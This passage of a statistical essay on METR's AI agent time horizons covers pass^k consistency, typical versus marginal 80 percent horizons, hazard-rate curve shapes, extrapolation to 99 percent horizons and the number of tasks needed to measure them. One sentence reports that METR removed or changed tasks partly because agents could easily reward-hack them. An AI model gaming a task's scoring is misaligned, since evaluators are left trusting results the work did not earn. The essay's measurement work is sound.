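That expected figure assumes that runs are independent and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for a given AI. Unanimity could mean that either assumption is wrong. If tasks differ in difficulty, runs agree because the agent can do some tasks and not others. But runs could also agree because of something unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the testing system that affects every run launched that day. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) checked for this by comparing pairs of runs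 launched together with pairs launched at different times. Pooled over all models, the extra correlation between runs launched together was −0.04 on the new suite and 0.01 on the old one, and both confidence intervals included zero. This is weak evidence against such faults. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13 percent of the time, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

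Differences in difficulty are the more likely explanation, but a single ranking of tasks from easy to hard may not capture them. Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each task its own difficulty but still includes a term for agreement between runs, which also makes extra runs of a task count for less. They include this term because one difficulty score per task and one ability score per AI leave out how well a particular AI suits a particular task. One AI may always fail a task that another of similar overall ability completes routinely, so a list of tasks that one AI can't do doesn't reliably predict which tasks the next will fail.

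METR's tasks may also make it unusually easy for agents to perform consistently, because they have clear instructions and a definite pass mark. In tests by Princeton researchers, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

### Horizons for several successes in a row

A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that single-attempt benchmarks measure capability, while people who deploy agents need them to succeed consistently over repeated attempts. If an agent solves a given task with probability p and its runs are independent, its pass^k for that task is p^k. Its pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of these p^k values, which can differ greatly from its average success rate raised to the power k. Agent A always solves 80% of its tasks and always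 fails the rest, so its pass^4 is 0.8, although 0.8⁴ is only 0.41.

Evaluators can estimate pass^4 from METR's existing data by calculating, for each task, the share of all possible sets of four runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent passed five runs out of six, five of the 15 possible sets contain only successes, so the estimate is one third.

The pass^4 horizon is the task length at which the chance of four straight successes falls to 50 percent. Merlet Echavarría calculated it from METR's records in an October 2026 preprint. According to Zhao's summary, T50 was 2.33 times as long as the pass^4 horizon on the old suite and 2.39 times as long on the new one, averaged over models. At that ratio, a model with a T50 of five hours would have a pass^4 horizon of about two hours.

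If every task were always or never solved, as with agent A, four straight successes would be no harder to get than one, and this ratio would be 1. If agents failed at random, as agent B does, they would have even odds of four straight successes at the task length where a single run succeeds 84 percent of the time, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. On METR's log-logistic curve, that length is shorter than T50 by a factor of 5.3^(1/β), which is 5.3 if β is 1 and about 7 with the slope that Barry fitted to all models. The measured ratio is about halfway between these two extremes on a multiplicative scale.

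The same curves give a single-run success rate of around 70 percent at the pass^4 horizon. If runs were independent, four in a row would succeed less than a quarter of the time, but they actually do so half the time. The pass^4 horizon is also longer than T80, which is four to six times shorter than T50 for most models. At the current doubling time of 129 days, the pass^4 horizon trails T50 by a little over five months, compared with 9 to 11 months for T80. But tasks at the pass^4 horizon still aren't safe to delegate, because the agent fails at least one of four runs on half of them.

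Zhao's estimates suggest that stronger models may be more consistent. Zhao measured how often two runs of the same task both succeed, mainly to study how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In Zhao's statistical model, this rate also determines the pass^4 ratio. The median estimate implies a ratio of about 2.5 for all 20 models on the new suite, but only about 2.0 for the ten with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. For the five such models on the old suite, it is about 1.7. If this trend is real, then as agents improve, a growing share of their failures comes from tasks they can't do at all rather than from bad luck on a particular run.

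Zhao does not draw that conclusion. A stronger model's horizon is closer to the longest tasks in the suite, which alone could change the estimate. The result also depends on the source of the human times. If only the tasks that METR timed people on are counted, the median for all models on the new suite corresponds to a ratio of about 3. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks might explain the change, but has not confirmed either explanation.

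### Typical tasks and random tasks

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss calls the two versions of T80 described earlier "typical" (for a task of average difficulty for its length) and "marginal" (for a random task of that length).

An example shows why the marginal T80 is shorter. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving a typical one-hour task. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier by two units of log-odds, and a third are harder by the same amount. The agent then solves 97 percent of the easier tasks and 35 percent of the harder ones, so it averages 71 percent across all three groups. To average 80 percent, it needs shorter tasks.

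The distinction between typical and marginal horizons closely matches the one between agents A and B. For agent B, every task of a given length is typical, so the two horizons are the same. For an agent that either always or never solves a given task, the typical task changes from always solved to never solved at T50, so its typical T80 and even its typical T99 equal its T50. Its marginal T80 would still be shorter, entirely because of differences between tasks. A typical T80 therefore mostly measures consistency from run to run, while a marginal T80 also reflects the tasks that the agent can't do.

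Moss estimated both horizons with a Bayesian version of item response theory, in which each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount specific to that task. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical T80 of 21.1 minutes and a marginal T80 of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

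Moss argued that the marginal T80 is the figure that matters in practice, and that METR's published T80s overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten. Using the marginal figure affects forecasts much less, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its growth rate. If growth stays exponential, the typical T80 in Moss's model reaches one month in February 2029, and the marginal T80 does so in October 2030.

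### Is METR's 80 percent horizon too long or too short?

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied in a comment on Moss's post that METR's T80 is closer to the marginal kind. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, hard or easy. METR doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it can't produce a typical T80.

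Kwa also argued that METR's T80 should be the shortest of the three figures, followed by the true marginal T80 and then the typical T80. METR's curve is shallower than the curve for a typical task of exactly known length because of error in the human times and real variation in difficulty. Removing the error should give the true marginal T80, and removing the variation as well should give the typical T80. Moss's results don't follow this order. For one leading model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical T80 was about 110 minutes, longer than METR's 42 as expected, but Moss's marginal T80 was only 5 minutes.

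Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is the right one. But in Barry's model, the T80s of recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of data, because Barry's T50s were often somewhat longer too, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

Barry tentatively attributes the disagreement with Moss to tasks whose human times were estimated, since estimates are less accurate than measurements. Moss's model uses a single parameter for how far difficulty departs from human time in both measured and estimated tasks. A task with a bad estimate therefore looks unusually hard or easy for AI, which increases the spread and shortens the marginal T80. Barry treated the two groups separately and defined the horizon using only measured tasks.

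Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's T80 a typical horizon, but did not accept that it was a marginal one either. Moss argued that getting a marginal horizon requires estimating the variation between tasks and explicitly averaging over it, which METR does not do. Barry replied that METR's curve still comes close to a marginal one, because the data used to fit it already include that variation.

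Kwa and Barry make the stronger argument. A curve fitted to all the runs will roughly follow the average success rate at each task length, whether or not anyone models the reasons for that rate. Results on short tasks also suggest that Moss's marginal estimates are too low. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98 percent of the time on 82 tasks of up to four minutes. Even if all its failures were on the 16 or so tasks that take longer than a few seconds, it passed those about 90 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 is stronger than Opus 4.5 but only three months newer, so a marginal T80 of five minutes would be surprising for Opus 4.5.

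Nguyen and Fithian's second model is a better test because it explicitly averages over differences between tasks, as Moss recommends. Unlike Moss's model, it also lets the amount of variation change with task length. They scored its 80 percent horizons (T80s) on families of tasks left out of the fit, with a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the T80 and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. On their best estimates, the model did better than the shared-slope curve, which gives Opus 4.6 a longer T80 than METR's curve does. Scoring Moss's and Barry's models the same way would show directly which has the more accurate T80.

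The main open question is how much of the variation between tasks is real and how much is error in the human times. Moss acknowledged that the marginal estimates are right only if the recorded times are, and that with one public figure per task, any correction would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Korenblit, a data science student, later found METR's individual timings and added the missing layer to the model, but did not report a new T80. The timings have a long tail of people who took far longer than others on the same task. ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. In the March note for METR, Barry listed treating difficulty and human time separately as a refinement still to explore, and thought it fairly unlikely to move the results outside the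 existing confidence intervals.

Better timing data would settle what the T80 is for tasks of known length, but people who delegate work rarely know the length. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a job can usually only guess how long a skilled person would need, and the guess may be no better than METR's estimates. Barry's definition doesn't count errors in such guesses against the agent, but they lower the success rate the manager gets, because some jobs that look like half an hour's work will take three hours. Even if Barry's longer T80 is correct, the manager will get 80 percent success only on jobs that look shorter than that.

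## What do existing data imply about 95 and 99 percent horizons?

METR publishes no T95 or T99, so any figure for either comes from extending a fitted curve to tasks much shorter than those that determined its shape. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a T50 of 59 minutes, T99 ranges from about 3 to 51 seconds across the main candidate curves.

The range is wide because runs near the middle of the curve provide most of the information. A run with a 50 percent chance of success provides about 25 times as much information about the curve's position as a run with a 99 percent chance, which nearly always succeeds whichever curve is right. METR's suite also has few tasks at the relevant lengths. Apart from single-step tasks that take seconds, only about 16 take four minutes or less. At those lengths, the estimate depends mostly on the formula chosen for the curve, and each formula corresponds to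 a different explanation of why agents fail.

### Three accounts of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. Ord suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human time, however far into a task it has already got. In survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate makes success decay exponentially, like a radioactive isotope:

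p = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at any success rate p is T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2. T80 is therefore about a third of T50, T90 about a seventh and T99 about one sixty-ninth.

This curve is based on a model that treats a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under this model, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The model also implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

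METR took its log-logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), from the theory of standardised tests, not from an account of how agents fail. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* supplies such an account. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one, and Hilton assumes that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. In his model, the task gets n random numbers and the AI gets m. Here n is proportional to the time the task takes a human, and m depends on the AI's ability. The AI succeeds if the largest number is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is m / (m + n), which is METR's curve with a slope of β = 1.

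Hilton ran METR's code on 14 language models and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13, mostly a little under 1. Errors in the human times would flatten a curve with a true slope of 1 by about that much. With a slope of 1, the hardest-subtask model puts T99 at 1/99 of T50, while a constant hazard puts it at 1/69, so the two models differ little even at 99 percent. Hilton considers both incomplete, because a constant hazard ignores recovery from small errors and the hardest-subtask model ignores failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that a more natural model would be one in which the agent faces subtasks of varying difficulty in sequence.

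Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard rate to change as a task goes on, using the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape κ determines whether the hazard rate falls (κ below 1), stays constant (κ equal to 1, which is Ord's curve) or rises (κ above 1). The horizon at success probability p is T50 × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/κ).

Hamilton started from a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer at a thousand times the rate, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors. An agent might similarly become more robust, if getting through the first few minutes of a task without failing shows that it has understood the problem.

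### A worked example

Two points determine either two-parameter curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these are the 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes.

For the log-logistic curve, β is 1.01, as calculated earlier. T99 is then 59 × (1/99)^(1/β) = 59 × 0.0107 = 0.63 minutes, or 38 seconds.

For the Weibull curve, κ is ln(ln 2 / ln 1.25) / ln(59/15) = 1.133 / 1.369, or 0.83. The ratio ln(1/0.99) / ln 2 is 0.0145, and raising it to the power 1/κ gives 0.0060. T99 is 59 × 0.0060 = 0.35 minutes, or 21 seconds.

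The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter. Fitting it to the T50 of 59 minutes gives a T99 of 59 × 0.0145 = 0.86 minutes, or 51 seconds, but the curve then misses the measured T80 by four minutes.

| Horizon | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| T50 | 59 min | 59 min | 59 min |
| T80 | 19 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| T95 | 4 min 22 s | 3 min 13 s | 2 min 32 s |
| T99 | 51 s | 38 s | 21 s |
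| T99.9 | 5.1 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |

The log-logistic horizon is 1.3 times the Weibull one at 95 percent, 1.8 times at 99 percent and 2.9 times at 99.9 percent. On very short tasks, all three curves make the failure rate proportional to task length raised to a power, which is β for the log-logistic curve, κ for the Weibull and 1 for a constant hazard. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore requires shortening the task by a factor of 10^(1/power), which is about 10 for a constant hazard or this log-logistic curve and 16 for this Weibull. As a result, the ratio of the log-logistic horizon to the Weibull one keeps growing with each extra nine of reliability.

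The same arithmetic makes T99 very sensitive to the values of T50 and T80. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, so its true T50 may have been more than 59 minutes. If T50 were 90 minutes and T80 stayed at 15, the log-logistic T99 would drop from 38 seconds to 14. Better results on long tasks would make the model look less reliable on short ones, only because the line through the two points would be flatter.

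METR's published horizons for newer models give equally odd results. Claude Opus 4.6, with a T50 of 12 hours and a T80 of 70 minutes, has a log-logistic T99 of 19 seconds. That is half the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a year earlier with a twelfth of the T50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, has a T99 of about 3 minutes. The 19-second figure is not a reliable estimate for Opus 4.6, because using the slope that Barry fitted to all models together, which improves predictions, raises it more than sixfold, to about 2 minutes.

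### Occasional lapses

Hamilton objects that METR's curve predicts that errors vanish on easy tasks, whereas real systems always keep some background rate of random error. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the Weibull curve, whose predicted failure rate also shrinks to zero as tasks get shorter, though more slowly.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes Barry's test of a 99.5 percent ceiling on the success rate. This ceiling does add a background failure rate, since an agent then fails at least one run in 200, however easy the task. Barry took the figure loosely from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. If the log-logistic curve with this ceiling passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two points, T99 is 20 seconds, slightly shorter than on the Weibull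 curve. There is no T99.9, and with a ceiling of 99 percent there would be no T99 either.

Barry found that the ceiling barely changed how well the curve predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. Existing data therefore can't distinguish a model with a T99.9 of four seconds from one that never reaches 99.9 percent at any task length. Barry also tried a curve with a much thicker tail, based on the Cauchy distribution. Drawn through the same two points, it gives a T99 of less than a tenth of a nanosecond. That curve was not among the better predictors, but it shows that two points in the middle of a curve do little to constrain its high-reliability end.

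### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton fitted both two-parameter curves to METR's data. Every AI model had a κ below 1, and the leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. METR's human contractors had a κ of about 0.37. More capable models had better scale parameters, but their κ was no lower. Hamilton took this to mean that developers had reduced the overall rate of error without giving agents the human tendency to fail less as a task goes on.

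Neither curve fits the data much better than the other. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for the other seven, while the log-logistic fitted slightly better in a pooled analysis. The two also performed about equally well in Barry's test on held-out task families. Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost every task.

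These results persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord accepted that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well, but found it decisive that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. There was already some evidence of this in the human results. Contractors succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but Ord had noticed that their success rate was still above 20 percent.

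Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's κ resembled that of other AI models, because its excellent T50 and ordinary T80 should have given it a low, human-like κ. METR's later corrections largely resolve the puzzle, since they brought the model's ratio of T50 to T80 close to those of its contemporaries.

Ord reports that the Weibull T99 is one twentieth of the log-logistic T99. Hamilton reports 10-fold and 100-fold gaps at two very high success rates. Both rates are misprinted as 99.9 percent, but the smaller gap presumably belongs to 99 percent. These gaps are far larger than the 1.8-fold gap in the worked example, where the two curves were made to agree at 80 percent. Curves fitted to all of a model's results don't have to agree there. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T50 stays at 59 minutes and κ is 0.6, which Ord says is about where the models cluster, T99 is 3 seconds, a twelfth of the log-logistic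 figure. But T80 also falls, from 15 minutes to 9, so much of the disagreement begins well before 99 percent.

Barry's two fits for Opus 4.6 nearly agree on both T50 and T80. Extending them to 99 percent gives about 8 seconds on the Weibull and 19 seconds on the log-logistic. This gap is 2.4-fold, so a 20-fold gap is not a general rule either.

Ord slightly favours the Weibull model because it seems more plausible a priori, but concludes that T99 is very uncertain. That preference depends on how agents fail during a task, and METR's success curves contain very little information about that.

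### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

A success curve compares different tasks. METR has results for some tasks that take 15 minutes and others that take two hours, but it never observes the same task at both lengths. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task.

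This agent fails 27 percent of 15-minute tasks. Its results, read as a survival curve, imply a 20 percent chance of failing in the second 15 minutes if it survives the first, and a 5 percent chance of failing in the last 15 minutes of the second hour if it survives until then. The hazard appears to fall by more than four fifths, but the agent never becomes more robust as it works. The hazard appears to fall because successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from easy tasks, which have a low hazard from the start.

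Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and suggested that a mixture of more and less able people could explain the human curve in the same way. The same objection applies to Hamilton's comparison between people and AI models, because the human figure combines many contractors while each AI figure describes one model. Part of the difference in κ may therefore come from variation among the contractors rather than better error correction.

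In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task, and all tasks share a Weibull shape k, which describes how the hazard changes within a task. Given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, a log-logistic success curve with slope β is consistent with any k of at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ is consistent with any k of at least κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out k below 0.6, but not a constant hazard (k = 1) or a rising one (k above 1). When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, fitting a Weibull curve gave a κ of 0.53, similar to the values that Ord had found persuasive.

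On METR's curve, β is 1 or less exactly when T50 is at least four times T80. Nearly every model in METR's published figures meets this condition, so these models' hazards could be falling, constant or rising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9, taken literally, would imply a rising hazard, but rounding alone could explain why the ratio is below four.

### What repeated runs suggest

Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. Two runs of a one-hour task expose an agent to the first hour's hazard twice. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed on both runs as often as it succeeds on a single two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with that success rate is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer.

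This comparison works even when some tasks are much harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. The curve for two successes is therefore 1/k doublings of task length away from the curve for one. A distance below 1 indicates a rising hazard.

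For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao estimates a distance of 0.53, with a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.93. At that estimate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed about as often as one run of an 87-minute task, whereas a constant hazard predicts two hours. The table counts the leading models (T50 of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fit) whose whole interval lies below 1.

| Data used | Old suite | New suite |
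|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs of runs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no interval lay entirely above 1, so none showed a falling hazard. Most of these combinations reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 600 separate findings. Zhao notes that failing to find a falling hazard does not prove there isn't one.

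The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. The last row of the table is the most serious problem, because tasks with measured human times should give the most trustworthy answer. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models on the new suite, the median distance was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only the timed tasks and 0.98 with only the estimated ones. Zhao has not established why both subsets give higher medians than the full suite.

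The method also needs several assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a shared fault makes runs succeed or fail together, two successes become more common and the hazard appears to rise. On the new suite, this correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to bring any leading model's estimate up to 1, and Zhao's test puts the excess correlation among runs launched together below 0.09. On the old suite, the test is too imprecise to rule out a large enough correlation, so Zhao instead relies on runs launched at different times.

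The mixture of easy and hard tasks must not change with length, and the overall success curve must be log-logistic. Nguyen and Fithian give reasons to doubt both. In their second model, the spread of difficulty can vary with task length, and their difficulty curve flattens between 2 and 30 minutes. Most of Zhao's results for leading models held when the data were restricted to tasks of eight minutes or more, which is somewhat reassuring. But when Zhao dropped the log-logistic assumption, every interval included 1.

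Errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect. Random errors of the usual kind make the distance look larger, and a rough correction for them lowered its median for leading models from 0.52 to 0.43 on the new suite. Zhao warns that the same correction would be too large if the errors were of a different type.

Even if all this holds, a rising hazard within tasks is only one interpretation. It depends on Zhao's assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Two-hour tasks might be more than twice as hard because they need ideas that shorter tasks don't. An agent would then show the same pattern without becoming more likely to fail as it works. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would have to run an agent repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

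With the answer, developers would know whether to work on compounding errors or on the hardest problems, but the answer would not determine T99. In Zhao's model, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 can come from a falling, constant or rising hazard, and T99 is the same in all three cases. For a whole population of tasks, T99 depends on how many short tasks are unusually hard for the agent. In the example with two kinds of task, T99 is about 25 seconds overall but three and a half minutes for the easy half. A user who could identify the easy tasks in advance would therefore have a T99 more than eight times as long for them, a far larger gain than the difference between the two curves in the worked example.

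### Forecasts at high reliability

In an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the T50 trend barely depends on which account of the curve is right, but that every high-reliability forecast, including T99, depends on it. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar holds that constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators report how success rates over repeated attempts vary from task to task, instead of only an average for each task length.

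In 2025, Ord had made such forecasts by assuming that the hazard rate is constant throughout a task. If that rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months, which would explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for T50 and T80. Ord estimated that T80 would reach any given length about one year after T50, T90 two years after, T99 four years after and T99.9 six years after, with two more years for each additional nine. The T99 delay is rounded up from 3.6 years, the time needed for the 6.1 doublings that close a 69-fold gap between T50 and T99.

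The forecast for T80 has roughly held up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a T50 of 59 minutes, and ten months later GPT-5.2 had a T80 of 66 minutes, although METR measured GPT-5.2 on the newer task suite. No published measurement can test the forecast for T99.

Horizon growth has since sped up, and at METR's current doubling time of 129 days, the constant-hazard delay for T99 shrinks to about 26 months. The log-logistic curve with Barry's shared slope puts T99 at about 1/237 of T50, for a delay of 33 months. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 puts it at about 1/1,160, for a delay of 43 months. These T99 estimates differ by a factor of 17, but the dates differ by less than a year and a half because horizons are growing exponentially with a short doubling time.

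That holds only if the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve and the success rate has no ceiling below 100 percent. If agents fail one run in 50 for reasons unrelated to task length, T99 will not exist however long T50 becomes. Progress on T99 would then depend on how soon developers can eliminate those failures, which can't be inferred from the growth of T50.

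## How many trials would it take to measure a 99 percent horizon?

To show that an agent succeeds more than 99 percent of the time at one task length, evaluators need about 300 different tasks of that length, or about 220 if they run each task eight times. That is roughly the size of METR's whole suite, whose tasks range from one second to 30 hours. The tasks also have to be almost free of errors, because one broken task in 220 would cut the estimated T99 by nearly half.

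### Counting runs when nothing fails

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. An unbroken record supports a success rate above p, with 95 percent confidence, if an agent at exactly p would produce that record at most 5 percent of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For p = 0.99, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs. As a rule of thumb, n is 3 divided by the failure rate.

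If the agent fails once, the evaluator has to add the chance of exactly one failure, n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, and the required n grows by more than half.

| Success rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These are minimum figures, and a good agent will often fail at least one run by bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

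Passing the test also gives only a lower bound on T99, because evaluators need to see some failures to locate it. At a length where the agent fails 1 percent of the time, 800 independent runs would produce about eight failures, and the 95 percent interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.4 to 2 percent. With a slope near 1, the failure rate on short tasks is roughly proportional to their length, so these runs would estimate T99 to within about a factor of two in either direction. METR (2026) also gives a factor of two as the usual error in its T50 estimates before recent models approached the limits of the task suite.

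Fitting a curve across task lengths reduces the number of tasks needed at each length, because each estimate also uses results from neighbouring lengths. But the estimate then depends on the choice of curve, and plausible curves give different horizons at 99 percent.

### Why more runs are not enough

Running a small set of tasks many times doesn't work well as a substitute for writing new tasks, even though another run is much cheaper than a new task, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. On tasks near its T50, GPT-5 has an estimated 83 percent chance of succeeding on a second run if the first succeeded, and 17 percent if the first failed. The difference between these chances, about 0.67, is the correlation between runs.

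Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the number of correlated observations that are worth one independent observation:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With eight runs per task and a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.9. Matching 299 independent runs therefore takes 299 × 5.9, or about 1,760 runs, on about 220 tasks.

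| Runs per task | Design effect | Total runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 1.7 | about 510 | about 255 |
| 8 | 5.9 | about 1,760 | about 220 |
| 25 | 17.8 | about 5,320 | about 213 |

Running each task eight times instead of once takes nearly six times as many runs in total and reduces the number of tasks needed by only about 80. By this formula, each length needs at least about 210 tasks, however many times each task is run. METR puts a full evaluation at about 1,000 runs, and its suite has 228 tasks across all lengths, so testing five lengths would take about five suites of that size. METR's tasks also come in 79 families, and a model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a family together, so the suite provides less information than 228 independent tasks would.

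The figure of 220 is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an average, and it somewhat overstates the number of tasks needed for a test with no failures. If success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution with the same correlation, about 160 tasks are enough.

The correlation is a bigger unknown. The value of 0.7 comes from tasks that GPT-5 solves about half the time, and it could be different for tasks that an agent nearly always solves. If the remaining failures are random lapses, the correlation is close to zero, and eight runs on each of about 40 tasks would be enough. If they all come from a few tasks that the agent always fails, evaluators would need 299 tasks. In one of the curves in his note for METR, Barry used a correlation of 0.1, which would mean about 64 tasks, but he assumed that value rather than estimating it. Evaluators can't easily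 measure the correlation in advance, because they need failures to estimate it and a reliable agent produces very few.

Adams, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed that METR measure 99.9 percent success by giving models many very short tasks. A reply pointed out that METR doesn't have 1,000 different one-minute tasks. The best it could do is run about 40 tasks 25 times each, and the model would probably pass every run because the 40 tasks include none that it fails. The arithmetic supports this. If an agent always fails one task in 100 and passes the rest, a random set of 40 has a 67 percent chance of including none that it fails. The agent would then pass all 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would suggest a success rate above 99.7 percent, but the agent's true rate is 99 percent.

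### Broken tasks

If 1 percent of tasks are broken, even a perfect agent appears only 99 percent reliable. More generally, the measured success rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of tasks that aren't broken. The table shows how much this shortens each horizon on METR's curve with a slope of 1.

| Horizon | 0.5% of tasks broken | 1% of tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| T50 | 1% shorter | 2% shorter |
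| T80 | 2.5% shorter | 5% shorter |
| T95 | 10% shorter | 20% shorter |
| T99 | 50% shorter | zero |

T99 halves in the middle column because the agent must now succeed on 99.5 percent of the sound tasks, which it does only when they are half as long. Scoring errors can also raise an agent's measured success rate. If the scoring program accepts half of all wrong answers, an agent that succeeds 98 percent of the time will appear to succeed 99 percent of the time.

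METR's suite shows how hard it is to get the error rate this low. In its January revision, METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because of confusing instructions, easy reward hacking or errors in the scoring. A perfect agent would still have passed many of these 55 tasks. But they make up about a third of the suite, even though METR had already checked that a person could complete every task. In a suite of 220 tasks for measuring T99, even two broken tasks would be too many.

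### Very short tasks

For the strongest models METR has measured, T99 probably falls between a few seconds and a few minutes. Dividing Mythos Preview's 17.4-hour T50 by 237, the T50-to-T99 ratio from the shared-slope curve, gives about four minutes. Much of that range falls in a gap between two groups of tasks in METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues aimed for single-step tasks that take 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes.

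Timing people is also harder on tasks this short. METR's usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds to every measurement, which could double the recorded time of a 30-second task. For the single-step tasks, METR's staff used a separate web app with a clock that starts after the general instructions. Even in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit often took 25 to 75 percent of the time. A T99 of four minutes could therefore mean quite different amounts of work, depending on when the clock starts.

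Failures on very short tasks may also have different causes from failures on longer ones. A single-step task consists of one choice, one word of code or a simple calculation, which the model completes without tools. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in half of them. GPT-4's most common failure was to repeat an action that had already failed. Neither failure is possible in a single-step task, so a perfect record on such tasks is weak evidence of how often an agent will give up on a four-minute task.

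The suite can't establish a 99 percent success rate even on tasks that take a few seconds. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and o1, passed essentially all of the 66 single-step tasks, but if each task is counted once, 66 tasks are only enough to support a success rate of about 96 percent. METR's staff passed 95 percent of their attempts (236 of 249), so there is no evidence that careful people reach 99 percent on these tasks either.

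### Is METR right not to publish a T99?

METR's estimate of 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band is about right, since the formula gives 299 for one run per task and no failures. If anything, the estimate is low, because locating T99 to within a factor of two takes about 800 tasks. METR is also right that broken tasks and choices of method matter far more at 99 percent than at 50 percent.

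The objection that the tasks would have to be very short will weaken as horizons grow. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, a T99 of four minutes would reach half an hour in about a year. But during that year T99 would be crossing the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a tiny change in the success rate would change T99 a lot, no matter how many tasks METR had.

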